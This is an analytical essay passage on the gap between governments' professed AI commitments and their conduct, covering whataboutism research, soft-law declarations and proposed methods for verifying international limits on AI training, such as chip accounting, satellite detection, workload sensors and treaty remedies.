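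Hypocrisy can also weaken a government's case against others. When Belarus forced down a passenger plane in 2021 and arrested a dissident on board, the United States and the EU condemned it. Russia accused them of double standards, pointing out that the Bolivian president's plane had to land in Vienna in 2013 after false reports that Edward Snowden was on it. People often call this kind of reply "whataboutism".

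Chow and Levin, in *The Diplomacy of Whataboutism and US Foreign Policy Attitudes* (2024), ran two survey experiments on how Americans react when a country answers US criticism by pointing to American misconduct. They surveyed 2,452 American adults in August and September 2021, and another 3,200 in January 2022 to see whether the US government could counter the accusation. Such replies significantly reduced support for criticising and punishing the other country, especially when the American misconduct was similar and recent. It made little difference whether the other country was friendly or hostile, and the US government's answers often failed to undo the effect.

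These effects were measured in surveys shortly after people read an argument, and a statistically significant effect may be too small to change policy. The finding about hostile accusers is still important for AI agreements. A state that accuses a rival of cheating would have trouble winning support at home if the rival could point to a recent breach by the accusing state, even if nobody at home trusted the rival.

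*Strategies of Contestation*, a survey experiment on alleged breaches of the rules on torture, trade and chemical weapons, found that accused governments can also soften the backlash by defending themselves, but what their supporters want from foreign policy limits the arguments they can use.

### Professed standards as a lever

Critics can use a government's stated standards to press it to change its conduct. Farrell and Finnemore suggested that exposure might force the United States to start "practicing what it preaches".

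The best-known case is the Helsinki Final Act, a political declaration that 35 states, including the Soviet Union, signed in 1975. It included a promise to respect human rights, which few people expected the Soviet Union to keep. The next year a group of Soviet dissidents began publicising breaches, and others in Eastern Europe followed. The authorities imprisoned many of them, but dissidents and foreign governments could now appeal to a standard that Soviet leaders had publicly accepted. Chile's ratification of the torture convention under Pinochet had a more direct effect because the convention was binding and a British court could apply it.

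Farrell and Finnemore's *Hypocrisy is a Useful Tool in Foreign Affairs* defends hypocrisy as a middle course. It argues that a United States without ideals would be vicious, while one whose words and deeds always matched could not work with governments that do bad things. This argument is persuasive for alliances with unpleasant governments but weaker for an agreement to limit a technology, because the other parties need each state to do what it promised.

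For a pledge to put pressure on a state, someone also has to invoke it when the state breaks it. Soviet dissidents could see the arrests they reported, but campaigners can't cite a pledge on military AI against an incident they never hear about.

### Whether repeated AI declarations wear out

In *Normative Inflation and the Crying Wolf Effect* (2026), the philosopher Luciano Floridi argues that governments have issued so many unenforced declarations on AI that each new one carries less weight. He compares this to printing money without producing more goods. Twenty-eight governments signed the Bletchley Declaration on AI safety in November 2023. Further statements followed at Seoul and Paris, and 88 countries and international organisations adopted another in New Delhi in early 2026. The villagers in Aesop's fable stop listening because there was no wolf, whereas Floridi thinks the dangers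 of AI are real but people have learned to expect no action after a warning.

In his account, audiences tire of hearing that every summit is historic, and their doubts about AI declarations can spread to other institutions. Companies and governments still have the same incentives to sign, because signing requires nothing of them and refusing looks bad. People who follow the subject closely become sceptical, while the general public may assume that someone is in charge and stop asking for binding rules. Brunsson's theory of organisations, in which strong talk relieves the pressure to act, predicts much the same.

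The opposing view is that soft rules can harden. Floridi accepts that this has happened. Decades of non-binding principles on data protection preceded the EU's binding privacy regulation, and the EU's AI Act drew on earlier ethical guidelines. He calls soft rules of this kind "iterative" and contrasts them with "substitutive" ones, which take the place of binding rules. To tell them apart early, he looks for four features:

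- an expiry date or scheduled review;
- a timetable for a binding agreement;
- duties for named actors;
- some monitoring or reporting.

He thinks a text with none of these is almost certainly substitutive, and one with all four may still fail. He judges the Bletchley, Seoul, Paris and New Delhi texts substitutive, along with UNESCO's 2021 recommendation on AI ethics. Only the OECD's AI principles arguably pass, because the organisation already had a system for members to review each other.

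The test is useful, but Floridi applies it rather strictly. The UNESCO text has a section on monitoring and evaluation, although it relies heavily on states to assess themselves. The Bletchley summit led to an international scientific report on AI safety, and Britain used the summit to launch the institute that now tests frontier models. A declaration can therefore accompany practical work that its text does not require.

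His central claim, that credibility is falling, is harder to establish. He says that evidence that declarations make binding agreements more likely would prove him wrong. This is a fair test, but he does not measure whether people take each new declaration less seriously than the last. The drop in endorsements at the military AI summits fits his account, though worsening relations between governments could explain it equally well. The Council of Europe opened a binding AI treaty for signature less than a year after Bletchley, but this is weak evidence against him because negotiations began before Bletchley and the treaty has wide exemptions.

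Declarations may also have had less credibility to lose than the comparison with inflation suggests. Suppose 95% of good-faith states and 90% of bad-faith ones would sign a declaration. An observer who was 70% confident that a state was acting in good faith should then be only 71% confident after it signs. This is true even of the first declaration, so observers who understood it at Bletchley had little reason to be disappointed afterwards. Floridi's argument applies more strongly to the public, who may mistake the signing ceremony for protection, and to campaigners, who spend time on each new text that they could have spent pressing for a law.

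Three years after the Bletchley summit, it is too early to conclude that nonbinding AI rules cannot become binding. Nuclear rules also took time. The first nuclear weapons appeared in 1945, but the International Atomic Energy Agency was not founded until 1957, and the Non-Proliferation Treaty was not signed until 1968. Floridi answers that AI changes over months rather than decades, and that the most powerful states and companies benefit from keeping the rules weak. The second point is more serious, because waiting longer will not change their incentives.

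## How AI agreements can be checked and designed against the gap

A government with a poor record can still make a credible promise if the other parties can check whether it complies. The latest American and Chinese understandings on AI leave little to check. In September 2026, the two governments agreed on a dialogue about what they now call "super intelligence" and a channel for reporting incidents (Stan, 2026, *US and China agree a super intelligence dialogue and incident channel*). In November, Presidents Trump and Xi agreed in Shenzhen that humans should stay in charge of major military decisions involving AI, but neither side has explained how this will work (Udinmwen, 2026, *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*).

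Researchers have made detailed proposals for verifying limits on AI training. Some of the proposed methods would work today, but these tend to be the ones governments are most likely to refuse.

### Why AI is hard to inspect

Whether states can verify an arms agreement depends partly on how easily outsiders can tell the technology's military uses from its civilian ones, and how widely armed forces and businesses use it. If the uses look alike, outsiders need close access to see what is going on, and if the technology is also widely used, that access will show them a lot that is unrelated to the agreement.

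Nuclear technology has only the first problem. The same enrichment plant can make reactor fuel or bomb material, so the Non-Proliferation Treaty needs inspectors. States accept them partly because a visitor to an enrichment plant learns little about tanks or submarines. Anti-satellite weapons had both problems by the late 1970s. A spacecraft that can repair a satellite can also wreck one, and both armies and companies had come to depend on satellites. The United States and the Soviet Union tried and failed three times between 1978 and 1989 to limit these weapons. The Soviet Union wanted the American Space Shuttle on the list of banned systems, and the United States struggled to find a way to prove that the shuttle was harmless.

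A technology can also become easier to check. A proposed freeze on ballistic missiles failed in 1964, partly because Soviet missiles and space rockets used the same boosters and launch sites, and Moscow rejected the inspections Washington wanted for both. By the early 1970s, newer missiles sat in silos and space rockets had grown larger, so American analysts could tell them apart from a distance, and the United States stopped asking for inspections.

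Coe and Vaynman (2019), in *Why Arms Control Is So Rare*, use a model to explain why states so often refuse inspectors. In the model, one state might arm and the other monitors it. The monitoring has to be good enough to deter secret arming without revealing so much that the monitoring state would rather exploit what it has learned, by attacking or by arming more effectively, than keep the agreement. If no level of monitoring meets both conditions, the two states cannot make a deal, even though both would be better off with one. If inspections revealed only whether a state was complying, some deal would always be possible in the model, however tempting it was to cheat.

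Coe and Vaynman's most striking case is Iraq. It had suspended its weapons of mass destruction programmes by 1996, but it kept obstructing the most intrusive inspections because it believed the United States would use them to help overthrow Saddam Hussein. The inspections therefore never reassured the United States, which invaded in 2003. Coe and Vaynman find the same trade-off between transparency and security in the arms races between the world wars and during the Cold War. Their cases cover almost 40% of the world's military spending over two centuries, which suggests that the problem is common, though not that it explains every failure. In a later book, Vaynman adds that domestic upheaval, such as a change of leader, can make rivals more willing to try an agreement.

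AI has more in common with satellites than with missiles on both counts, but its parts differ.

| Part of an AI system | Can outsiders tell a forbidden use from a permitted one? | What an inspection might expose |
|---|---|---|
| AI chips | They can recognise and count the chips, but the same chip can train a chatbot or a targeting system | How much compute a state has, and where |
| Data centres | They can see large ones, but not what the computers inside are doing | Customers, research plans and targets for an attack |
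| Model weights (the numbers a model learns in training) | Only with close access, and anyone holding the files can copy them | The whole model, which an inspector could steal |
| Deployed software | Only with close access, and an update can change what it does | How a weapon works and how to defeat it |

Most proposals start with chips and data centres for this reason. The University of Oxford's *Verification for International AI Governance* predicts severe political obstacles to detailed rules for AI in mobile devices such as weapons. The drone in the invented pledge is one of these devices, and its forbidden mode is only a software setting.

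Counting chips does not reveal which safety tests a developer has applied, what the results were or how people use the finished system. *Verification of Frontier AI* (2025), a United Nations brief by scientific advisers, lists these among the claims that states may want to verify.

### Four proposals

Three reports and a draft treaty contain most of the ideas now under discussion. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) examines how a state could check where AI chips are, whether anyone is using them for a large training run, and whether the model that evaluators test is the real one. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) describes "six layers" of evidence about the models, data and code that large data centres use.

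In *Part III* of a series on flexible hardware-enabled guarantees, Aarne and Petrie (2025) propose attaching a small, tamper-resistant processor to each powerful AI chip. This processor could report what the chip had done or stop it from breaking agreed rules. In *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) draft a complete treaty that the United States and China would lead.

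| Proposal | Main method | A weakness it acknowledges |
|---|---|---|
| Scher and Thiergart | Inspectors at first, technical methods as they mature | Most of the methods need years of research |
| Baker and colleagues | Six largely independent kinds of evidence | Cheats could probably get around the technical layers for now |
| Aarne and Petrie | A guarantee processor on each powerful chip | Rival states would have to trust its design and manufacture |
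| Scher and colleagues | Chips in monitored sites, plus limits on research | New AI methods could undermine it, and the political will does not exist |

The draft treaty would ban training runs of more than 10²⁴ operations and require approval for runs above 10²². Anyone with more computing power in one place than 16 Nvidia H100 chips (about $500,000 in 2025) would have to keep it in a monitored facility. Some developers had already gone well past the proposed limit by 2025. Scher and colleagues estimate that training the Chinese model DeepSeek-R1 took about 4 × 10²⁴ operations. The treaty would be a very deep agreement, so Downs and colleagues would expect it to need strong enforcement.

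In their reports on methods, Scher and Thiergart point out that physical access can often substitute for technology that does not yet exist, while Aarne and Petrie hope that trusted hardware can do what would otherwise require access. If Coe and Vaynman are right that states refuse access, trusted hardware is more promising in the long run, but it also needs much more preparation. American, Chinese and British researchers have begun to work on these questions together. Their paper, *US-China Verification of Frontier AI* (Shih, Song and colleagues, 2026), examines the possibilities and limits of cooperation between the two countries.

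### Finding the chips

*Chip accounting* means recording each AI chip when a factory makes it and tracking it to the data centre where it is used. Few companies can make the most advanced chips. TSMC in Taiwan fabricates almost all of them, three firms supply the high-bandwidth memory they need, and one Dutch firm, ASML, makes the essential lithography machines. Inspectors at a small number of factories could therefore record nearly all new production.

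Older chips are harder to find. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) cites work by the research group Epoch AI, which traced 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million frontier AI chips to an owner but identified the buildings for only 15% of them, partly because it looked only for large sites. Koopmanschap and Barten expect about a million chips to remain unexplained after further work. Smuggling, which may already have brought more than 100,000 chips a year into China, would add to the uncertainty.

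At a declared site, inspectors could count the chips and install cameras to check that none are removed. They would miss undeclared sites and, without further measures, would not know what the chips were computing. Governments could start these inspections immediately if they agreed to admit the inspectors. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) also rates inspection as ready to use, but describes it as labour-intensive and not continuous. Inspectors could visit less often if chips reported their own location, but those chips would first need better protection against tampering.

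Satellites can search for undeclared sites without anyone's permission, mainly by looking for unusual buildings and cooling equipment. Koopmanschap and Barten conclude that they reliably find sites of 10,000 H100s (about ten megawatts) or more. Detection gets much worse below that size. But if a state tries to hide a site, outsiders cannot rule out one with 10,000 to 100,000 chips. The 10,000 figure comes from one study of public images, so intelligence agencies may do better. *Could Underwater Data Centers Pose a Risk to AI Treaty Verification?* (2026) examines whether heat, sound or appearance could reveal a data centre hidden in the sea.

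A rough calculation shows why the size of a hidden site matters. An H100 can perform about 10¹⁵ operations a second at a precision common in training. At 40% of that rate, 1,000 chips would reach the draft treaty's limit of 10²⁴ operations in about four weeks. Sixteen chips, the most anyone could keep together without monitoring, would need about five years. The 16-chip rule is therefore fairly safe by the treaty's own standard, but no one could enforce it with satellites alone.

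Koopmanschap and Barten compared eight proposals and found less in them about detecting hidden sites than about monitoring known ones. They think detecting hidden sites is the part of verification most likely to fail as algorithms improve and dangerous training needs fewer chips. Scher and Thiergart reached a similar judgment in 2024 and recommended tracking chips rather than relying on searches for hidden sites.

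### Seeing what the chips do

Once inspectors know where the chips are, they can ask the operator to account for the hours the chips ran. A data centre running 10,000 H100s for 30 days uses 7.2 million chip-hours. If its records cover only 7 million, the missing 200,000 could have supplied about 3 × 10²³ operations at the same 40% efficiency. That is below the level at which the draft treaty bans a training run, but far above the level at which a run needs approval.

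The records could also be false, so the inspectors would want to rerun a random sample of the declared work and compare the results. To do this without leaking secrets, they would need a data centre that both sides trusted, and nobody has built one. *A system overview for near-term, low-trust AI compute verification* argues that totals are not enough in any case, whether they measure the size of a training run or how a data centre divides its time between training and serving users.

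Baker and colleagues describe three technical ways to collect better evidence: secure logs kept by the chips themselves, *network taps* that record the data passing between chips, and sensors outside the chips that measure signals such as power use. Logs could give the fullest picture, but existing chips may not be secure enough for their logs to be trusted. Taps and sensors could work with chips that data centres already own, but they give less direct evidence of what a program does.

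Scher and Thiergart favour the simpler approach of restricting the connections between groups of chips. A group of 128, for example, could have fast internal links and very slow links to everything else. It could still answer users' questions, because text takes little bandwidth to send, but it could not efficiently join a large training run. This would make permitted use look different from forbidden use, much as silos did for missiles. The method needs only small changes to existing equipment, but it would become less effective if developers learned to train models with less communication between chips.

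Cankaya, Kryś and colleagues (2026), in *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors*, designed a device that would record all data entering and leaving a data centre without revealing it to the verifier. The device computes a short code, called a hash, from each piece of data, and the verifier keeps only the hashes. The verifier can later pick some at random and require the operator to send the original data to a secure facility, which checks that the data match the hashes. If an operator had falsified one record in a thousand, 3,200 random checks would have a 96% chance of catching it. The design would prevent an operator from sending the results of hidden work out through the monitored cables, but it would not directly prevent the work itself, and someone would still have to guard the building. The researchers have specified the device but not built it, and they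 estimate that a small team of engineers could build a demonstration version in a few months.

Sensors have better experimental evidence behind them. Kimpson (2026), in *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current*, recorded the electric current that one Nvidia H200 chip drew over 23.4 hours. Software trained to recognize permitted work raised an alarm at anything else. In a continuous test, it caught all 188 periods of AI training hidden among permitted work, usually within a few seconds. Two earlier tests in 2026 used software trained on examples of forbidden work instead. They classified 97% and 98% of cases correctly, but did worse against some disguises that were not in the training examples.

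These results are encouraging, but they come from a small model on a single chip. Kimpson's monitor raised one false alarm in 8.8 hours of permitted work. At the same rate, a data centre with 10,000 chips would produce more than 1,100 false alarms an hour, so inspectors would need a way to combine the signals or ignore brief ones. The monitor also depends on recordings of permitted work, and if the operator corrupts them, it can miss hidden training. Inspectors can expose some of these failures by running a known training job and checking whether the alarm sounds.

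Hardware-enabled guarantees have a different problem because each side may suspect the other of hiding a flaw in the device. Aarne and Petrie cite the suspicion that the US National Security Agency weakened an encryption method that NIST later withdrew. They suggest using two processors, one from each bloc, and shutting the device down if their results differ. They also suggest taking apart a random sample of finished devices. If inspectors examined one in a thousand, a state that slipped 1,000 altered devices into production would have a 63% chance of getting caught. With ten altered devices, the chance would be about 1%. Random testing therefore protects fairly well against tampering on the scale that a large training run needs, but Aarne and Petrie note that a thief might need only one altered device to steal a model.

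### Informants, interviews and spies

The other three of the six layers depend on people. Whistleblowers can reveal what no sensor would, such as the purpose of a project or the existence of a second site. Interviews can turn up contradictions between employees' accounts. Intelligence agencies can recruit sources and intercept messages without the other government's consent. All three have long been used in other fields, and Baker and colleagues think they could provide some assurance with relatively little preparation.

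Nobody knows how well whistleblowing and intelligence gathering would work for checking AI agreements. Whistleblowing depends on how many people know about a violation and how loyal they are. A defector exposed the Soviet biological weapons programme, but a project that relied on AI agents would have fewer people who could defect. Intelligence can also be hard to share without exposing its source.

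People matter most where an agreement limits research, because a researcher can improve an algorithm without using many chips. The draft treaty would restrict some research for this reason. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (2026) lists 28 possible ways to check such limits, grouped by purpose: finding covert projects, monitoring high-risk organisations, checking the use of declared chips and preventing dangerous knowledge from spreading. Limits on research are probably harder to verify than limits on chips, and they intrude further into ordinary scientific work because the same idea might improve both a medical model and a dangerous one.

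### What silence is worth

Suppose a government thinks there is a 30% chance that its rival has a hidden AI programme. It sets up a monitoring system that never raises a false alarm and would catch 80% of such programmes. A year passes and the system finds nothing.

Out of 100 rivals like this one, 30 would have a hidden programme, and the system would miss 6 of them. It would also stay silent about the 70 that had none. By Bayes' rule, the chance of a hidden programme is now

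6 / (6 + 70) ≈ 8%

If the system caught only 20% of programmes, it would miss 24 of the 30. The chance would then be 24 / (24 + 70), or about 26%, so the government would learn almost nothing from a year without a detection.

| Share of hidden programmes the system would catch | Chance of a hidden programme after silence |
|---|---|
| 0% | 30% |
| 20% | 26% |
| 50% | 18% |
| 80% | 8% |
| 95% | 2% |

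A government can easily misjudge which row it is in. If it believes its system catches 80% of programmes but the rival has quietly disabled the system, the government will put the chance that the rival has a programme at 8% when it should still be 30%. It would be better off with no system, because it would then know it was guessing. A verifier can reduce this danger by regularly testing its own system with staged violations.

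Several weak verification methods can together be fairly effective. Four independent methods that each catch 20% of secret programmes would together catch about 59%. If the chance that a state had such a programme was 30% beforehand, finding nothing with all four methods would lower it to 15%. If all four would miss the same programmes, however, the chance would only fall to 26%. Satellites and power records, for example, are both better at finding large sites than small ones, so a defector's report would usually add more to satellite images than power records would. *Verification methods for international AI agreements* (2024) compares combined methods to slices of Swiss cheese, in which one slice covers another's holes, and recommends that teams try to defeat a system before states rely on it.

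The starting figure of 30% is a guess. *Additional research for Plan A*, from the team behind the AI 2040 scenario, reports that team members had different intuitions about covert projects and remain substantially uncertain. A government that started at 60% would still be at 23% after the better system detected nothing. Even a low figure does not show that the rival will keep its promise in future, because that also depends on what it could gain before being caught.

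### Remedies for vagueness, drift and incapacity

Inspections mainly address deceit. Two older agreements, the Chemical Weapons Convention and the Montreal Protocol, also offer remedies for other causes of the gap.

The Chemical Weapons Convention, which took effect in 1997, handles definitions well. It bans any toxic chemical intended for a weapon and lists particular chemicals that members must declare. The general ban covers substances not yet invented, while the lists give inspectors something definite to look for. Members can update the lists, and in 2019 they added the Novichok nerve agents, one of which had poisoned people in Salisbury, England, the year before. An AI agreement could similarly combine a general ban on certain dangerous capabilities with a limit on training compute, such as 10²⁴ operations, which a council could lower as algorithms improved. Either rule would be firmer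 than a promise of "appropriate" human judgment.

The convention also requires each member to pass criminal laws against what it bans and to name a national authority. AI agreements would need such laws even more, because companies own most of the chips, and a government cannot promise inspectors access to private buildings it has no legal power to open. But these laws can also reopen the gap between policy and conduct. The 1998 American law implementing the convention lets the president refuse an inspection on national security grounds and forbids inspectors to send samples abroad for analysis. Other members can cite both exceptions to justify their own.

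Chemical inspections raise some of the same worries about trade secrets as AI inspections. Inspectors from the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW) can set their instruments to report only whether a sample matches a relevant chemical, without identifying the company's other ingredients. Privacy-preserving checks of AI chips are meant to give similarly narrow answers. If they worked, they would ease the trade-off between transparency and security, and might make AI easier to inspect than its wide use suggests.

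The OPCW confirmed the destruction of every declared chemical weapons stockpile, about 72,000 tonnes. The United States finished in July 2023, eleven years after its final deadline, because destroying the weapons safely was slow and expensive. It was open about the delay, and the other members responded with closer reporting instead of penalties. That response was appropriate because the United States had struggled to meet the deadline and had not tried to deceive them.

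Syria was a much worse case. It joined the Chemical Weapons Convention in 2013 and gave up about 1,300 tonnes of chemicals, but its declaration was incomplete. OPCW investigators later concluded that its air force had used sarin and chlorine in 2017, and in 2021 members suspended its voting rights. The convention lets any member demand a "challenge inspection" of a suspicious site at short notice, but no member did so in its first 25 years. Governments may have worried about finding nothing, revealing their intelligence or prompting a demand in return. The draft AI treaty also provides for challenge inspections, and states could be just as reluctant to request them.

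The 1987 Montreal Protocol on the ozone layer helped states that lacked money and staff. It gave developing countries ten extra years to make most of the early cuts. Richer members set up a fund that has approved roughly $4 billion, part of which pays for small ozone offices in more than 140 countries. Each office has a budget and a defined job, unlike the US agencies that added AI governance to existing employees' other duties. An AI agreement could fund national chip registries and inspectors in the same way.

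When a member violates the Montreal Protocol, a committee first asks it to explain, then usually agrees a plan with it, and can recommend cautions or the loss of privileges if the plan fails. In 1995 Russia admitted that it could not stop making ozone-depleting chemicals on time. Other members asked for a schedule and limits on exports, and donors paid to close the factories, which ended production in 2000. A large fine would have left Russia with less money to stop production.

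An AI agreement could respond to a late report with questions and an extra inspection, respond to a refused inspection by suspending chip sales, and save the heaviest penalties for a confirmed secret training run. Threats of small penalties for minor violations are easier to believe, since few governments would abandon a valuable agreement over missing paperwork. Small penalties also make false alarms less harmful. In the earlier model, a wrong accusation ended the bargain, which made honesty less worthwhile.

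The Montreal Protocol offers only limited lessons for AI agreements. Downs and colleagues doubted that it required much that polluters were not already prepared to do. Violations could also be detected from abroad because the banned gases spread, whereas a secret training run releases nothing that a distant laboratory could measure in the air. In 2018 scientists reported that emissions of one banned gas, CFC-11, had been rising for about five years, and measurements from Korea and Japan later traced much of the increase to eastern China. China's national reports had not revealed the problem. The Chinese government closed illegal producers, and emissions soon fell.

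### Leaving openly

Verification cannot stop a state from leaving an agreement. In February 2023 Russia announced that it was suspending its participation in New START, the last treaty limiting American and Russian long-range nuclear weapons, including the exchange of information the treaty required. The United States did not need inspections to detect the suspension, because Russia had announced it. *The Future of Nuclear Arms Control* notes that earlier agreements on intermediate-range missiles, observation flights and conventional forces in Europe had already collapsed.

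In Coe and Vaynman's model, a state can shut out the inspectors before it arms, which gives its rival an immediate warning but also ends the rival's access. The longer the forbidden work takes, the more useful the warning is. A country that expels nuclear inspectors may still need months or years to build a bomb. A country with 100,000 H100s in a monitored data centre could exceed the draft treaty's training limit about seven hours after expelling inspectors, at the efficiency assumed earlier. Turning that compute into something useful would take longer, especially if the country had kept its promise not to do the research.

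A required notice period gives the other parties time to respond only if the departing state respects it. Hardware could enforce a delay more reliably. For example, chips could stop working unless they regularly received a fresh licence that both sides had approved. This would make it harder to break out of an agreement, but would also let a rival switch off hospitals' and companies' AI systems during a dispute by withholding approval. Governments that worry about inspectors learning too much would have even more reason to refuse chips that gave a rival this power.
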